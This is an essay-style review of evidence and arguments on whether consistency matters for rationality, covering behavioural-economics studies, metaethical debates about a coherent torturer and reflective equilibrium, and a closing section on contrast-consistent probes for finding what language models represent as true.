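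The reviewers also found little evidence that people are worse off for showing framing effects, in which they respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. They then asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples they had missed. Those who replied named ten studies, and the reviewers thought one was worth a closer look. In it, people had placed hypothetical bets that broke a rule of probability. Arkes and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence for harm is not evidence that there is none. Many researchers may have assumed the harm and never measured it.

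This doesn't count against the defect view, which doesn't imply that inconsistency is expensive. It is more of a problem for people who recommend consistency because it saves money. But they can point to the four experiments, in which inconsistent people did lose money and most of them soon changed their answers. If people correct themselves this quickly, we wouldn't expect to find anyone whom a trader had exploited for long, but we also wouldn't if inconsistency were harmless because nobody tries to exploit it. We can't tell from the review which explanation is right.

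The size and visibility of the losses probably matter. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden had people choose and price bets for real money over six rounds. No trader exploited them, and the reversals did not become less common. This suggests that people correct an inconsistency when they can see it costing them money. A symptom theorist would expect this, since a loss gives people a reason to look for a mistake. But the correction may not improve their choices in other ways. When two bets are worth almost the same, becoming consistent protects someone from the trader but gains her almost nothing else.

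Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment that shows a different kind of downside. Researchers gave 27 legal professionals and 127 advanced law students the files of two rape cases in which the main evidence was a DNA match. Some read about the test's reliability as probabilities, while others read the same information as counts, such as how many people in every 100,000 would match without being the source of the DNA.

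| | Professionals, probabilities | Professionals, counts | Students, probabilities | Students, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly estimated the chance that the DNA was the defendant's | 13% | 68% | 1% | 44% |
| Found the defendant guilty | 45% | 32% | 55% | 33% |

The evidence was the same, so whether a defendant is convicted may depend on how an expert witness words it. The harm falls on the defendant, so looking for jurors who had lost money would not reveal it. Courts could remove the inconsistency by always using either one of the formats, but people make far more correct estimates with counts. To choose between the formats, a court has to ask which one gets people closer to the truth.

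### Fitting the method to the surroundings

Arkes and colleagues would use ecological rationality instead of coherence as a general test of rationality. A method is ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which someone uses it. To find out whether it does, a researcher identifies the person's goal, the available methods and the relevant features of the environment, then works out which method is likely to do best there.

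Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, argues that the axioms of decision theory should be the standard for rational choice only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where a person can list every possible event and consequence. A lottery is a small world, but a game of chess and a picnic, Savage's own examples, are not. A politician who wants the shortest tour of 50 cities has about 3 × 10⁶² routes to compare, more than any computer could check. She can get a fairly good route by always going to the nearest city she hasn't visited.

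To show how much work full consistency would take, Arkes and colleagues imagine someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. She would have 4,498,500 pairs of beliefs to check for conflicts. At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days (they say over six years, which seems to be a mistake).

Simple rules often lose little accuracy. The take-the-best rule from the previous section, which stops at the first clue favouring one option, ignores most of the available information. But a study of 51 environments found that in 90% to 97% of comparisons, the clues were arranged so that a rule of this kind would make the same choice as one that weighed them all. When people have only a small sample to learn from, the simple rule can predict better, because it has less to estimate.

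Some apparent inconsistencies also come from following one rule consistently. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest declines the last apple in a bowl but would have taken it if there had been another. He violates a standard requirement of consistent choice, that adding an option should not make someone switch between two others. But his choices make sense once we know that he thinks it rude to take the last apple. As with the Allais choices in the first section, we have to know what a person cares about before we can tell whether his choices conflict.

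Judging methods by their results is simple when the task is to guess which of two cities is larger. But when people disagree about what a good result would be, or won't know the result for decades, a conflict between two judgements may be the only sign that something is wrong.

### Economists and a cancer test

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, tested whether people who gave consistent answers about prostate cancer also knew more about it. At a meeting of the American Economic Association in 2006, an interviewer stopped men who looked at least 40 and offered them $3 or a Swiss chocolate bar for answering questions about the disease. Of the 133 who took part, 123 were economists, who should know the rules of probability better than most people.

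To measure accuracy, the interviewer asked how likely an American man is to be diagnosed with prostate cancer during his life, and how likely he is to die of it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. The average answers were 27% and 6%.

The measure of consistency used different questions, about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. The interviewer said that 5% of men in their 50s without symptoms test positive the first time, and that 2.5% have the disease. He then asked for two more probabilities:

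- that a man has cancer, given that he tests positive
- that a man tests positive, given that he has cancer

Let x be the share of men who both have cancer and test positive. The first probability is x/5% and the second is x/2.5%, so the first must be half the second. The published estimates, 34% and 68%, meet this condition, but so would 10% and 20%, which are badly wrong.

Twenty-four men were perfectly consistent. The table shows the typical error in the answers that more and less consistent men gave about diagnosis and death. A factor of 2 means an answer was twice or half the published figure.

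| Groups compared | More consistent | Less consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly consistent men and everyone else | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| More consistent half and less consistent half | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Most consistent quarter and least consistent quarter | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Men without gross errors of probability and men with them | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The more consistent group did worse in all four comparisons, but these overlap, and the first two differences could easily be due to chance. Among the 125 men with complete answers, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.042, which is indistinguishable from zero. With a sample this size, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.22 to 0.13, so a strong link between consistency and accuracy is unlikely, but a weak one is possible. An earlier version of the paper, *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?* (2010), described the consistent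 economists as "substantially less accurate". By 2016, Berg and colleagues had softened this to "if anything, less accurate", which fits the data better.

The main limitation is that no rule of probability connects the two sets of questions. Someone can work out that one number should be half another without knowing how many men die of prostate cancer. The study found that economists who were careful with the arithmetic didn't know more about the disease, but it doesn't show whether the arithmetic would have helped them use what they knew.

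Some of the answers suggest that it would. Because only 2.5% of men have cancer and 5% test positive, at most half of those who test positive can have it. Yet 36 respondents gave a figure above 50%. The 45 men who made this or a similar gross error typically put the chance at almost twice the published 34%, while the others were about a tenth too low. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since any answer above 50% counted as a gross error. But it shows how consistency can improve accuracy when it connects an unknown quantity to facts a person already has. Berg and colleagues still found no benefit from consistency when they averaged the errors over all the beliefs they had asked about.

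They also looked for an effect on behaviour. Nearly half of the men had taken the PSA test, and the consistent ones were neither more nor less likely to have done so. But the men's beliefs about cancer had little to do with whether they took the test. Many had followed their doctor's advice, and most said they had never weighed the pros and cons. Inconsistent beliefs can't do much harm to someone who doesn't act on them. Experts also disagreed about whether healthy men should take the test, so taking it wasn't clearly a good or bad decision.

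### Consistent choices and household wealth

The best evidence that consistent people do better comes from the Netherlands. For *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 25 choices each to 1,182 adults from a representative panel and compared the consistency of those choices with household wealth.

Their measure is easiest to understand with a shopper who has 10 to spend on apples and pears and prefers more fruit to less.

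| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 10 | 8 |

On the first day she bought 2 apples and 4 pears, though she could have bought the second day's fruit for 2 less, so she seems to prefer the first combination. On the second day she bought 4 apples and 2 pears, though the first day's fruit would have cost 2 less, so she also seems to prefer the second combination. No fixed ranking fits both choices. If she had made each purchase on the other day, she would have got the same fruit for 16 instead of 20.

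The consistency index measures how serious such a conflict is. Suppose a bundle counts as rejected only if it cost less than some fraction of what she spent. If the fraction is 0.9, the threshold is 9, and her choices still conflict because the other bundle costs 8. At 0.8 the threshold is 8, so neither bundle counts as rejected and the conflict disappears. Her index is 0.8, the largest fraction that removes every conflict. Someone with no conflicts has an index of 1.

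In the experiment, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one. The computer then picked an account at random, and only the points in that account counted. The exchange rate between blue and red points changed each round. At the end, participants received one euro for every four points they had earned in one of the rounds. Their average index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated participants who chose at random. According to the appendix by Choi and colleagues, 22.8% of participants had no conflicts.

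Choi and colleagues' main analysis of wealth covered 517 households and used the index score of whoever managed each household's finances. Among people with similar incomes, education, jobs, ages and families, a score one standard deviation higher went with 18% more wealth. Other versions of the analysis gave between 15% and 19%. The median household in the wider sample owned €93,000, so 18% would be nearly €17,000. The uncertainty is large, however, as the reported statistics imply a range from about 3% to 33%.

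### Whether consistency makes people richer

Consistency wasn't randomly assigned, so something else may explain why the more consistent people were wealthier. Perhaps people who earned more in the past are both richer and more consistent. Choi and colleagues controlled for household income from two and four years earlier, and the link between consistency and wealth hardly changed. It also changed little when they controlled for attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or how long people expected to live. These results make those explanations less likely, but they can't rule out others, such as inheritance or growing up in a well-organized home.

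Choi and colleagues treat consistency as a sign of a broader ability to make decisions, and don't claim that it earns money by itself. They call it "necessary, but not sufficient" for good decisions. For example, someone who puts every point in the blue account in every round has a perfect consistency index of 1. But in some rounds he could have either 50 blue points or 100 red ones. The computer is equally likely to pick either account, so by choosing blue he gives up half of what he could expect to win. Teaching people to always choose blue would make them perfectly consistent in the experiment without making them richer outside it.

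For this reason the researchers also calculated a stricter index, which penalizes both inconsistency and plainly inferior choices of this kind. The average score was 0.733, compared with 0.881 on the ordinary index. Surprisingly, the stricter index did not help predict wealth once the ordinary one was taken into account. The result therefore offers no evidence that people who avoided inferior choices in the experiment were wealthier. The researchers suspect that the stricter index measures the same ability as the ordinary one, but less precisely.

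General intelligence might also explain the link between consistency and wealth. Some participants took a test of three questions whose obvious answers are wrong. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Scores on this test correlated only weakly with the consistency index (0.193). Each extra correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, and controlling for test scores somewhat weakened the link between consistency and wealth but did not remove it. The index therefore does not just measure the same thing as the test. But three questions are a crude measure of intelligence, and the index may also reflect patience, attention or comfort with computers.

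The households' investments hint at how the ability might work. People with a higher index kept slightly less of their wealth in bank accounts and were more likely to own a home, and Dutch tax law strongly favoured home ownership. If they were richer because they understood the tax rules, their wealth came from knowing something about the world, and their consistency was a sign that they tended to learn such things.

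### Shoppers in China and Denmark

If the index measures a general ability, people who choose consistently in an experiment should also do so elsewhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The customers made 22 choices much like those in the Dutch experiment. The researchers also calculated a second index from two years of records of the customers' meat and vegetable purchases. The two indexes were uncorrelated, and three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

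The difference between gambling and buying food does not fully explain this. In a second experiment, 302 other customers made choices about risk, sharing money and food, and those who were more consistent in one task tended to be more consistent in the others. But customers who bought meat consistently in the supermarket were only slightly more likely to buy fruit or snacks consistently. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency is a set of separate skills. In the experiments it depended on mental ability, simple rules and practice, while in the supermarket it also varied with the season, the time of day and special offers.

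Chen and colleagues did not look at wealth, so their findings don't contradict the Dutch result, but they do weaken one explanation of it. If people who are consistent in an experiment aren't even consistent when buying meat and vegetables, it is less likely that the Dutch participants with high scores grew rich by being more consistent in everything they did. Their scores may instead reflect a skill that matters for investments and mortgages but not for groceries. But supermarket records are a rough measure of consistency, because the researchers had to combine every kind of meat into one product with one monthly price.

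Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, used the barcodes of everything that 1,664 Danish households bought in 2015. They estimate that inconsistent choices wasted around half of the average household's day-to-day budget. Dean and Martin (2011), who grouped purchases by month and type of product, had found that the inconsistencies in household shopping were "small in absolute terms". The estimates differ so much that how researchers group purchases must matter a great deal.

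A figure of one half is hard to take literally. Someone who buys coffee on Monday and none on Tuesday may just have enough coffee, and a family may want fish one night because it had chicken the night before. Crawford and Pless reply that their measure varies with people's state of mind, which it would not do if it captured only such noise. Shoppers who reported stress, or worry about money, were more consistent than others in similar circumstances. This is good evidence that the measure captures more than noise, though part of the estimated waste could still be noise.

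Crawford and Pless think that worry makes people pay more attention to prices. If so, consistency depends on how much attention a person gives to a decision as well as on skill. The most consistent shoppers were also more likely to be stressed, so they were not better off in every other way.

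## Values that are consistent and wrong

Researchers could check the economists' guesses about prostate cancer against published figures, and compare the Dutch households' choices with how much the households had saved. Values are harder to check. If two perfectly consistent people want different things, no published figure shows which of them wants the right things.

Philosophers often discuss this problem through an imaginary Caligula who values torturing people for fun. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, credits the example to Allan Gibbard, but it is best known from Sharon Street's work. This Caligula is more coherent than any real person. He still approves of torture even though he has no false beliefs about what it does to his victims, has imagined living differently, and has drawn every conclusion that follows from his values.

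### What Caligula gets wrong

Street thinks that people's reasons depend on their own values and the facts, but that people can still be wrong about their reasons. In Hopster's example, Laura orders bluefin tuna. She may not know that the species is endangered, or she may know it and disapprove of eating endangered animals, but not think of this when she orders. Or she may never have imagined that her choice of dinner could matter. If she cares about being informed and imaginative, each of these is a mistake by her own standards. Caligula makes no such mistake, so Street accepts that he has reason to torture people, though she can add that everyone else has reason to stop him.

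Moral realists, who think that some things are right or wrong regardless of anyone's attitudes, say that Caligula is mistaken about what matters. For Derek Parfit, someone who doesn't care about agony is failing to respond to a reason, much as someone who ignores evidence is. This fits what most people would say about torture, but the surveys Hopster cites suggest that people don't treat all moral questions this way. Most participants in one study classed both early abortion and robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as moral issues, but they treated the robbery as having an objective answer in 60% to 85% of cases and abortion in only 15%. People in another study became more relativist as the individuals they were judging became more foreign, up to extraterrestrials. If a perfectly coherent torturer seems alien enough, people may be more relativist about him than about a bank robber.

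Street also asks why realists expect their own values to be correct. Countless sets of values are coherent, including those of someone who cares only about counting blades of grass. If the truth about value has nothing to do with our attitudes, she argues, believing that we have found it is like being sure of winning a lottery. A realist can reply that we give lottery tickets equal chances because we know how the draw works, and that we need not think cruelty is as likely to be good as kindness. This seems right, but it relies on our existing sense of what is plausible. Caligula could rely on his own sense of plausibility in the same way, and he would never discover through reflection that it was faulty.

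Moral facts also might not settle what to do. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) imagines two communities whose moral words pick out different properties. Killing one person to save five has the property that guides the first community, while letting the five die has the property that guides the second. Both communities could know everything about both properties and still disagree about whether to kill the one. Similarly, Caligula might agree that torture has the property other people call wrongness, and still ask why he should avoid it. Parfit could answer that anyone who understood that there was a decisive reason not to torture would have no such question left. The disagreement is then about whether there are reasons for Caligula that don't come from his values.

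Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, denies that Caligula could be coherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), she argues from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. When they decide that something is worth doing, they give it value, so they must value their own capacity to choose. They must then value the same capacity in other people. If the argument works, consistency alone rules out torture for fun. But critics object that something can be necessary for value without being valuable. For example, music requires air, but we can love music without caring about air for its own sake. Caligula could also ask why valuing his own capacity to choose commits him to valuing anyone else's.

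Some philosophers who share Street's starting point look for Caligula's mistake in his relations with other people. James Lenman thinks people rule out torture for fun by deliberating together, so Caligula's failure is political rather than a failure to reflect. Dale Dorsey describes an immoralist as socially dysfunctional and self-defeating, someone who undermines our shared understanding of ourselves as social creatures. These accounts explain well why a community would condemn Caligula, but they give him less reason to change, because an emperor with an army doesn't need the community's agreement.

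### Smith's hope of convergence

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), suggests another way coherence might lead to the right values. In his view, people have reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has desires that form a coherent and unified whole. Smith thinks that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation, and that if they would not, there are no reasons of this kind.

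Smith explains how reflection could change what people want. Suppose a woman wants to visit one friend who is ill and to phone another who is lonely. She may notice that a general desire for people to be well would unify these two desires, and come to have it. The general desire might then lead her to help strangers. The same method would make a cruel man crueller. Suppose Caligula enjoys hurting a senator and also a cook. The general desire that best unifies these is for people to suffer, and if he acquires it, he will want to hurt people he had never thought about.

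Smith points out that people often reach agreement by arguing about morality, as they largely have about slavery. This is some evidence for convergence among humans, who share many needs and sympathies. It is weaker evidence for convergence among all possible rational agents, because most of those arguments appealed to concerns that both sides already had. In later work Smith tried to derive a concern for others from what it takes to be an ideal agent, which would make Caligula's desires defective. That argument resembles Korsgaard's and has to overcome similar doubts. If it fails, Smith's theory implies that nobody has the kind of reason Smith set out to explain, though it doesn't imply that Caligula is right to torture people.

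### Reflective equilibrium

Real people never start out with perfectly coherent values, and they usually improve them by what John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman had already described something similar for the rules of logic. People start from their considered judgements, the ones they make confidently when they are calm and have nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they find less credible, and they continue until their principles and judgements agree.

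Carlsmith gives a familiar example, which consists of three claims:

- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

Each claim seems plausible, but they can't all be true. Giving up any one would remove the conflict. Someone might decide that buying the suit is wrong, that distance matters, or even that rescuing the nearby child is optional. In reflective equilibrium, the person gives up whichever claim they find least credible.

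This is why critics such as Richard Brandt thought the method could only rearrange people's prejudices. Imagine a slaveholder who believes that it is wrong to own people, that the workers on his plantation are people, and that he may own them. If he is surest of the last belief, he can restore consistency by deciding that the workers aren't fully people, or that only some people have a right to be free. He then has a more systematic defence of slavery than he started with. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath discuss a stranger case, someone whose considered judgements include a duty to kill people at random now and then. That person could follow the method without error and arrive at a principle requiring murder.

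Rawls's conditions on considered judgements would exclude some of these values. The slaveholder profits from slavery, so his opinion of it shouldn't count as a starting point. But a neighbour with no slaves might sincerely agree with him, and the random killer gains nothing from killing. Norman Daniels recommended a wider search for equilibrium, which includes rival moral theories and what we know about psychology and society. This is an improvement, because theories about the inferiority of enslaved people were false, and a slaveholder who relied on them would have had to consider the evidence against them. The wider search doesn't help with someone whose values never depended on a factual mistake.

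Another defence is that there is no alternative. Any argument in ethics has to begin from judgements that seem true to somebody, and Brandt's critics could ask where he got his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon accepts that moral reasoning needs substantive judgements to work on, and concludes that we can't construct all our reasons out of a procedure. One could also allow only reasonable starting judgements into the process, but Kelly and McGrath argue that this requirement, rather than the process itself, would then explain much of why the resulting views were reasonable. As with the witnesses who named the same burglar, agreement between judgements supports them only if each has some credibility to begin with.

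### Why someone who denies moral truth should be systematic

Someone who believes in moral truth can treat intuitions as evidence and principles as theories that explain it. Carlsmith asks why someone who rejects moral truth should systematize their intuitions, when they could do whatever seems sensible in each case and ignore the conflicts. One objection is that slaveholders could have said the same. Carlsmith agrees that this is a worry, but says that people who deny moral truth first have to explain what would make the slaveholders' intuitions wrong and why being more systematic would correct them.

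Carlsmith thinks that treating consistency as a personal preference, like wanting to collect stamps, gives it too little importance and the wrong kind. A preference for order would be one concern among many, and it is hard to see why it should outweigh preventing a death. Nor does anyone need that preference to avoid a plain contradiction, since even someone who doesn't care about consistency must either buy the suit or not buy it.

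Circular preferences are harder to dismiss, because people can have them. Carlsmith's example comes from an argument about population, which starts with a world of very happy people. Making them all slightly happier and adding many others whose lives are barely worth living seems to improve the world. Giving everyone an equal share of well-being, while raising the average, seems to improve it again. Steps like these can lead to an enormous population of barely happy lizards, which many people think is far worse than the original world. Someone who accepts each step but still prefers the original world to the final one has circular preferences.

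Someone could exploit this person with a money pump, but Carlsmith, like Bales, doubts that this danger is common enough to give her much reason to change. To become consistent, she would also have to give up her wish to help people, her belief in equality or her horror at the lizards, and she may care about each of these more than a dollar. Carlsmith adds that she can't decide which to give up by asking which change would help her win, because what counts as winning depends on the values she is trying to settle.

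He thinks circular preferences cause trouble beyond the lost dollar. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery gives her an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives her an even chance of oranges or grapes. The first seems better, because she prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes. But the second also seems better, because she prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears. If she follows both comparisons, she has to choose each lottery over the other, which is impossible.

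Carlsmith saves most of his positive answer for a second essay, but he begins it in the first. He regards ethics as a very general form of deciding what to do. Someone who looks for her "true" utility function, as though it were hidden inside her, is putting off a decision she has to make herself. This view gives people who deny moral truth a good reason to notice conflicts. A man who buys the suit, for example, is already treating distant children differently from nearby ones, perhaps without realizing that he has made that choice. The view gives anti-realists less reason to insist on a complete system, and even realists can't assume that moral truths form one.

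### Silencing a desire to look consistent

Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares as someone who cares about resolving his own inconsistencies, but Soares has also warned against doing it badly. In *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, he describes "false consistency", in which people with conflicting desires or beliefs suppress all but one of them. For example, Alice presses Bob to help with her homework. Bob doesn't want to but can't explain why, so he decides that his reluctance doesn't count and agrees. The reluctance remains and turns into frustration.

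In another example, someone asks Carol how long a homeless person should spend in prison for stealing $10,000 from a middle-class family. She says five years. Then she has to sentence a rich banker who stole $10 million. Her first thought is about ten years, but this seems inconsistent with her earlier answer, so she says life. She might have done better to ask whether five years was too long, or whether a sentence should rise in proportion to the sum. Because she treated her first answer as fixed, the banker's punishment depended on which question she was asked first.

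Soares calls consistency a virtue and treats inconsistency as a red flag, which is close to the symptom view. To resolve such conflicts, he advises imagining a negotiation in which each side explains its worries, and looking for a decision every side can accept. When there is no time for this, he says people should do what they think is right, even if part of them objects, and return to the objection later. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, go further and argue that it can be appropriate to have inconsistent desires and leave them unresolved. For example, someone whose brother has been sent to prison for a serious crime may want him to be free and also want him to serve his sentence. Either desire would be hard to give up without ignoring something that matters.

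An objection that someone can't yet put into words may be the only sign that their principles are wrong. A slaveholder who felt uneasy at an auction could have become more consistent by suppressing the feeling, but he would have been a worse man for it. Negotiation between the parts of a person helps only when some part objects, and Caligula has no such part. Someone who feels uneasy about treating a foreigner as an equal, on the other hand, may need to overcome the feeling. Inner conflict is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which side is right.

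### Sensible prices built on a random number

Carol's second answer followed logically from an arbitrary first one. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found the same pattern in the prices people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including computer accessories, wine and chocolates. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay for it. The students knew their answers could commit them to a real purchase.

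The digits have nothing to do with what the products are worth, but students with digits in the top half offered between 57% and 107% more than those in the bottom half, depending on the product. The table compares the average offers of the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
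| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Better wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Within each column, the prices make sense. Both groups offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one, as did over 95% of individual students. But students with high digits offered more than twice as much for the ordinary wine as those with low digits offered for the better one. The researchers could discover this only by comparing students whose digits differed by chance, not by checking whether each student's prices were consistent with each other.

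The students may not have known what such products usually cost. Another experiment avoided this problem by using an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. The researchers played it to 132 people through headphones, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. People asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those asked about 10 cents. Both groups sensibly wanted more for longer noises, and the gap between them persisted as they heard more.

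Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results. Oscar Bergman and colleagues (2010) found that arbitrary numbers affected what people in Sweden would pay for goods, though less among those who did better on a test of cognitive ability. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides (2021) combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect overall. So the original figures probably exaggerate how much a random number affects the prices people give. The experiment still illustrates well how a set of judgements can be orderly because they all depend on the same bad starting point.

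### Preferences and what is worth choosing

If a random number can influence what someone wants, why should rational choice aim at satisfying wants? Wedgwood argues in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that it shouldn't. He thinks rational people maximize expected goodness instead. Unlike most critics, he tries to show that the usual theory fails on its own terms. He argues that no ordinary kind of preference is both consistent enough for a utility function to measure and still needed once we have measured it.

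Feelings respond to one aspect of a thing at a time. Someone can, without being irrational, like a friend's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous. These mixed feelings don't produce a single ranking, so if "preferring" one thing to another means liking it more, no utility function can represent the person's preferences.

Preferring might instead mean choosing. Wedgwood borrows an example from John Broome, in which someone can choose a career in the army or the church and reasonably considers both acceptable. Then the army offers a second post, identical except that it pays $500 more. The better offer makes the original army post unacceptable, but the church is still acceptable. So whether she chooses the church over the original post depends on what else is on offer, and a utility function that gives each career a fixed score can't represent this.

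The remaining possibility is that a preference is a judgement that one option is better, but to guide choice, this has to be a judgement about how good each option can be expected to be. Suppose someone is 51% sure that A is better than B by 1 point, and 49% sure that B is better than A by 100. She thinks A is probably better, but she should choose B, because choosing A would be worse by 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.49 points on average. Preferences based on expected goodness can't be circular, because they follow the order of numbers. But then her estimates of goodness already determine what she should choose, and we no longer need to mention preferences.

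On this account, people who aim at what is good get consistency as a by-product, at least if their degrees of belief are coherent. But Wedgwood has to say what kind of goodness he means, because it seems reasonable to take 100 units of an ordinary good for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201, although the gamble is worth 100.5 on average. He therefore introduces a special kind of value, "choiceworthiness", which already allows for such preferences and can depend on the alternatives. He says a full account of it would take much more work. Until we have one, a defender of preferences could suspect that choiceworthiness is whatever makes the theory work.

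On Wedgwood's view, doubt about values also affects what a person should choose. Imagine an emperor who is 90% sure that torture is harmless fun worth 1 point, and 10% sure that it is an atrocity worth −1,000. Torturing someone has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −99.1, so he should refrain, however much he would enjoy it. If he went by his preferences alone, the doubt would matter only if he wanted to avoid atrocities. This argument doesn't apply to the original Caligula, who might have no doubts. To criticize him, Wedgwood would have to say that a rational person couldn't be so sure that torture is good, and requiring his beliefs to be coherent wouldn't establish that.

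### Where an outside standard could come from

An approach to ethics that aims at good outcomes needs a way to tell which outcomes are good without just repeating the judgements being tested. No instrument measures how good an outcome is, but people can get several kinds of evidence about it.

They can find out what influences their judgements. Ariely and colleagues could see that the students' prices were unreliable without knowing the right price of a keyboard, because the prices varied with the digits, which everyone agrees are irrelevant. A court could test Carol's sentencing the same way by giving other people the same two cases in the opposite order. If the sentences change, the order is influencing them, and Carol should trust her first answer less. The method assumes that we can recognize an irrelevant factor. Most people would say that a victim's nationality is irrelevant to how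 bad torture is, but Caligula thinks the victim's pain is irrelevant.

Consulting people whose judgements don't depend on one's own also helps. The people a slaveholder has enslaved can tell him what slavery is like, and they have no interest in defending it. They aren't impartial, since they have an interest in ending it, but he can check much of what they say. For a realist, their testimony is evidence of how bad slavery is. Someone who thinks that values depend on the agent can use it too, because the slaveholder can learn from it what he would be approving of if he understood slavery fully.

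People can also try things and see what happens. A student who buys the keyboard will find out whether she uses it. Carol can look at whether long prison sentences prevent theft and what they do to prisoners and their families. Such facts often settle disagreements between people who want roughly the same things. But Carol can't learn from them how much a year of a thief's life matters compared with a family's savings. For that she has to rely on a value judgement she finds credible in itself.

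Caligula already knows all the facts about torture and enjoys hearing from his victims, so neither more information nor their testimony would change his mind. He is already winning if the correct utility function is the one that matches an agent's own deepest values, but if it doesn't depend on his values, he is doing terribly and has no way to find out. In that case, other people can only restrain him or try to ensure that the next emperor grows up with better values to reflect on.

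## Training language models to agree with themselves

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of writing. Its developers then train it further, usually on examples and ratings from people. But people make mistakes, and some tasks are too hard for them to judge, so researchers have looked for ways to use a model's agreement with itself as a substitute for human judgement.

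### Looking for truth inside a model

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search. The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and turns each into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". The researchers feed both statements to the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" statements and all the "No" statements, so that the last word alone doesn't distinguish the two. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the activations, then gives each statement a probability of being true. If these are p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

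L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. Credences of 0.61 and 0.4, like those of the forecaster in an earlier section, would receive a penalty of only 0.0001. But a probe could avoid this penalty by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second part penalizes probabilities near 0.5. This second penalty is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1.

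Neither part uses the correct answers. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe stayed as accurate. This suggests that the probe detected something more reliable than what the model wrote.

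Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on every question leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe could be perfectly consistent and wrong about everything. The method sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues labeled the groups in whichever way gave the higher accuracy, though they also suggest a way to decide without knowing the answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem extends to any feature that some questions have and others lack, such as containing the letter k. If a probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when a question has the feature, and does the reverse when it doesn't, its loss is zero on every question, as it would be for a probe that always recognized the truth. The proof shows that such probes are possible, not that training will find them. Which probe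 training finds depends on what stands out most in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues used probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the probes did this well. They then added a sentence to each review giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice, and told the model that Alice was an expert whom everyone copied. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. A model with further training in following instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when the text repeated Alice's view several times.

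Even when the method worked, consistency may have contributed little. Farquhar and colleagues cite a comparison by Emmons, based on the original experiments, in which a standard statistical technique without the consistency loss did about 97% to 98% as well. Both methods may have worked because truth was the most prominent difference between the statements.

### Labels that predict each other

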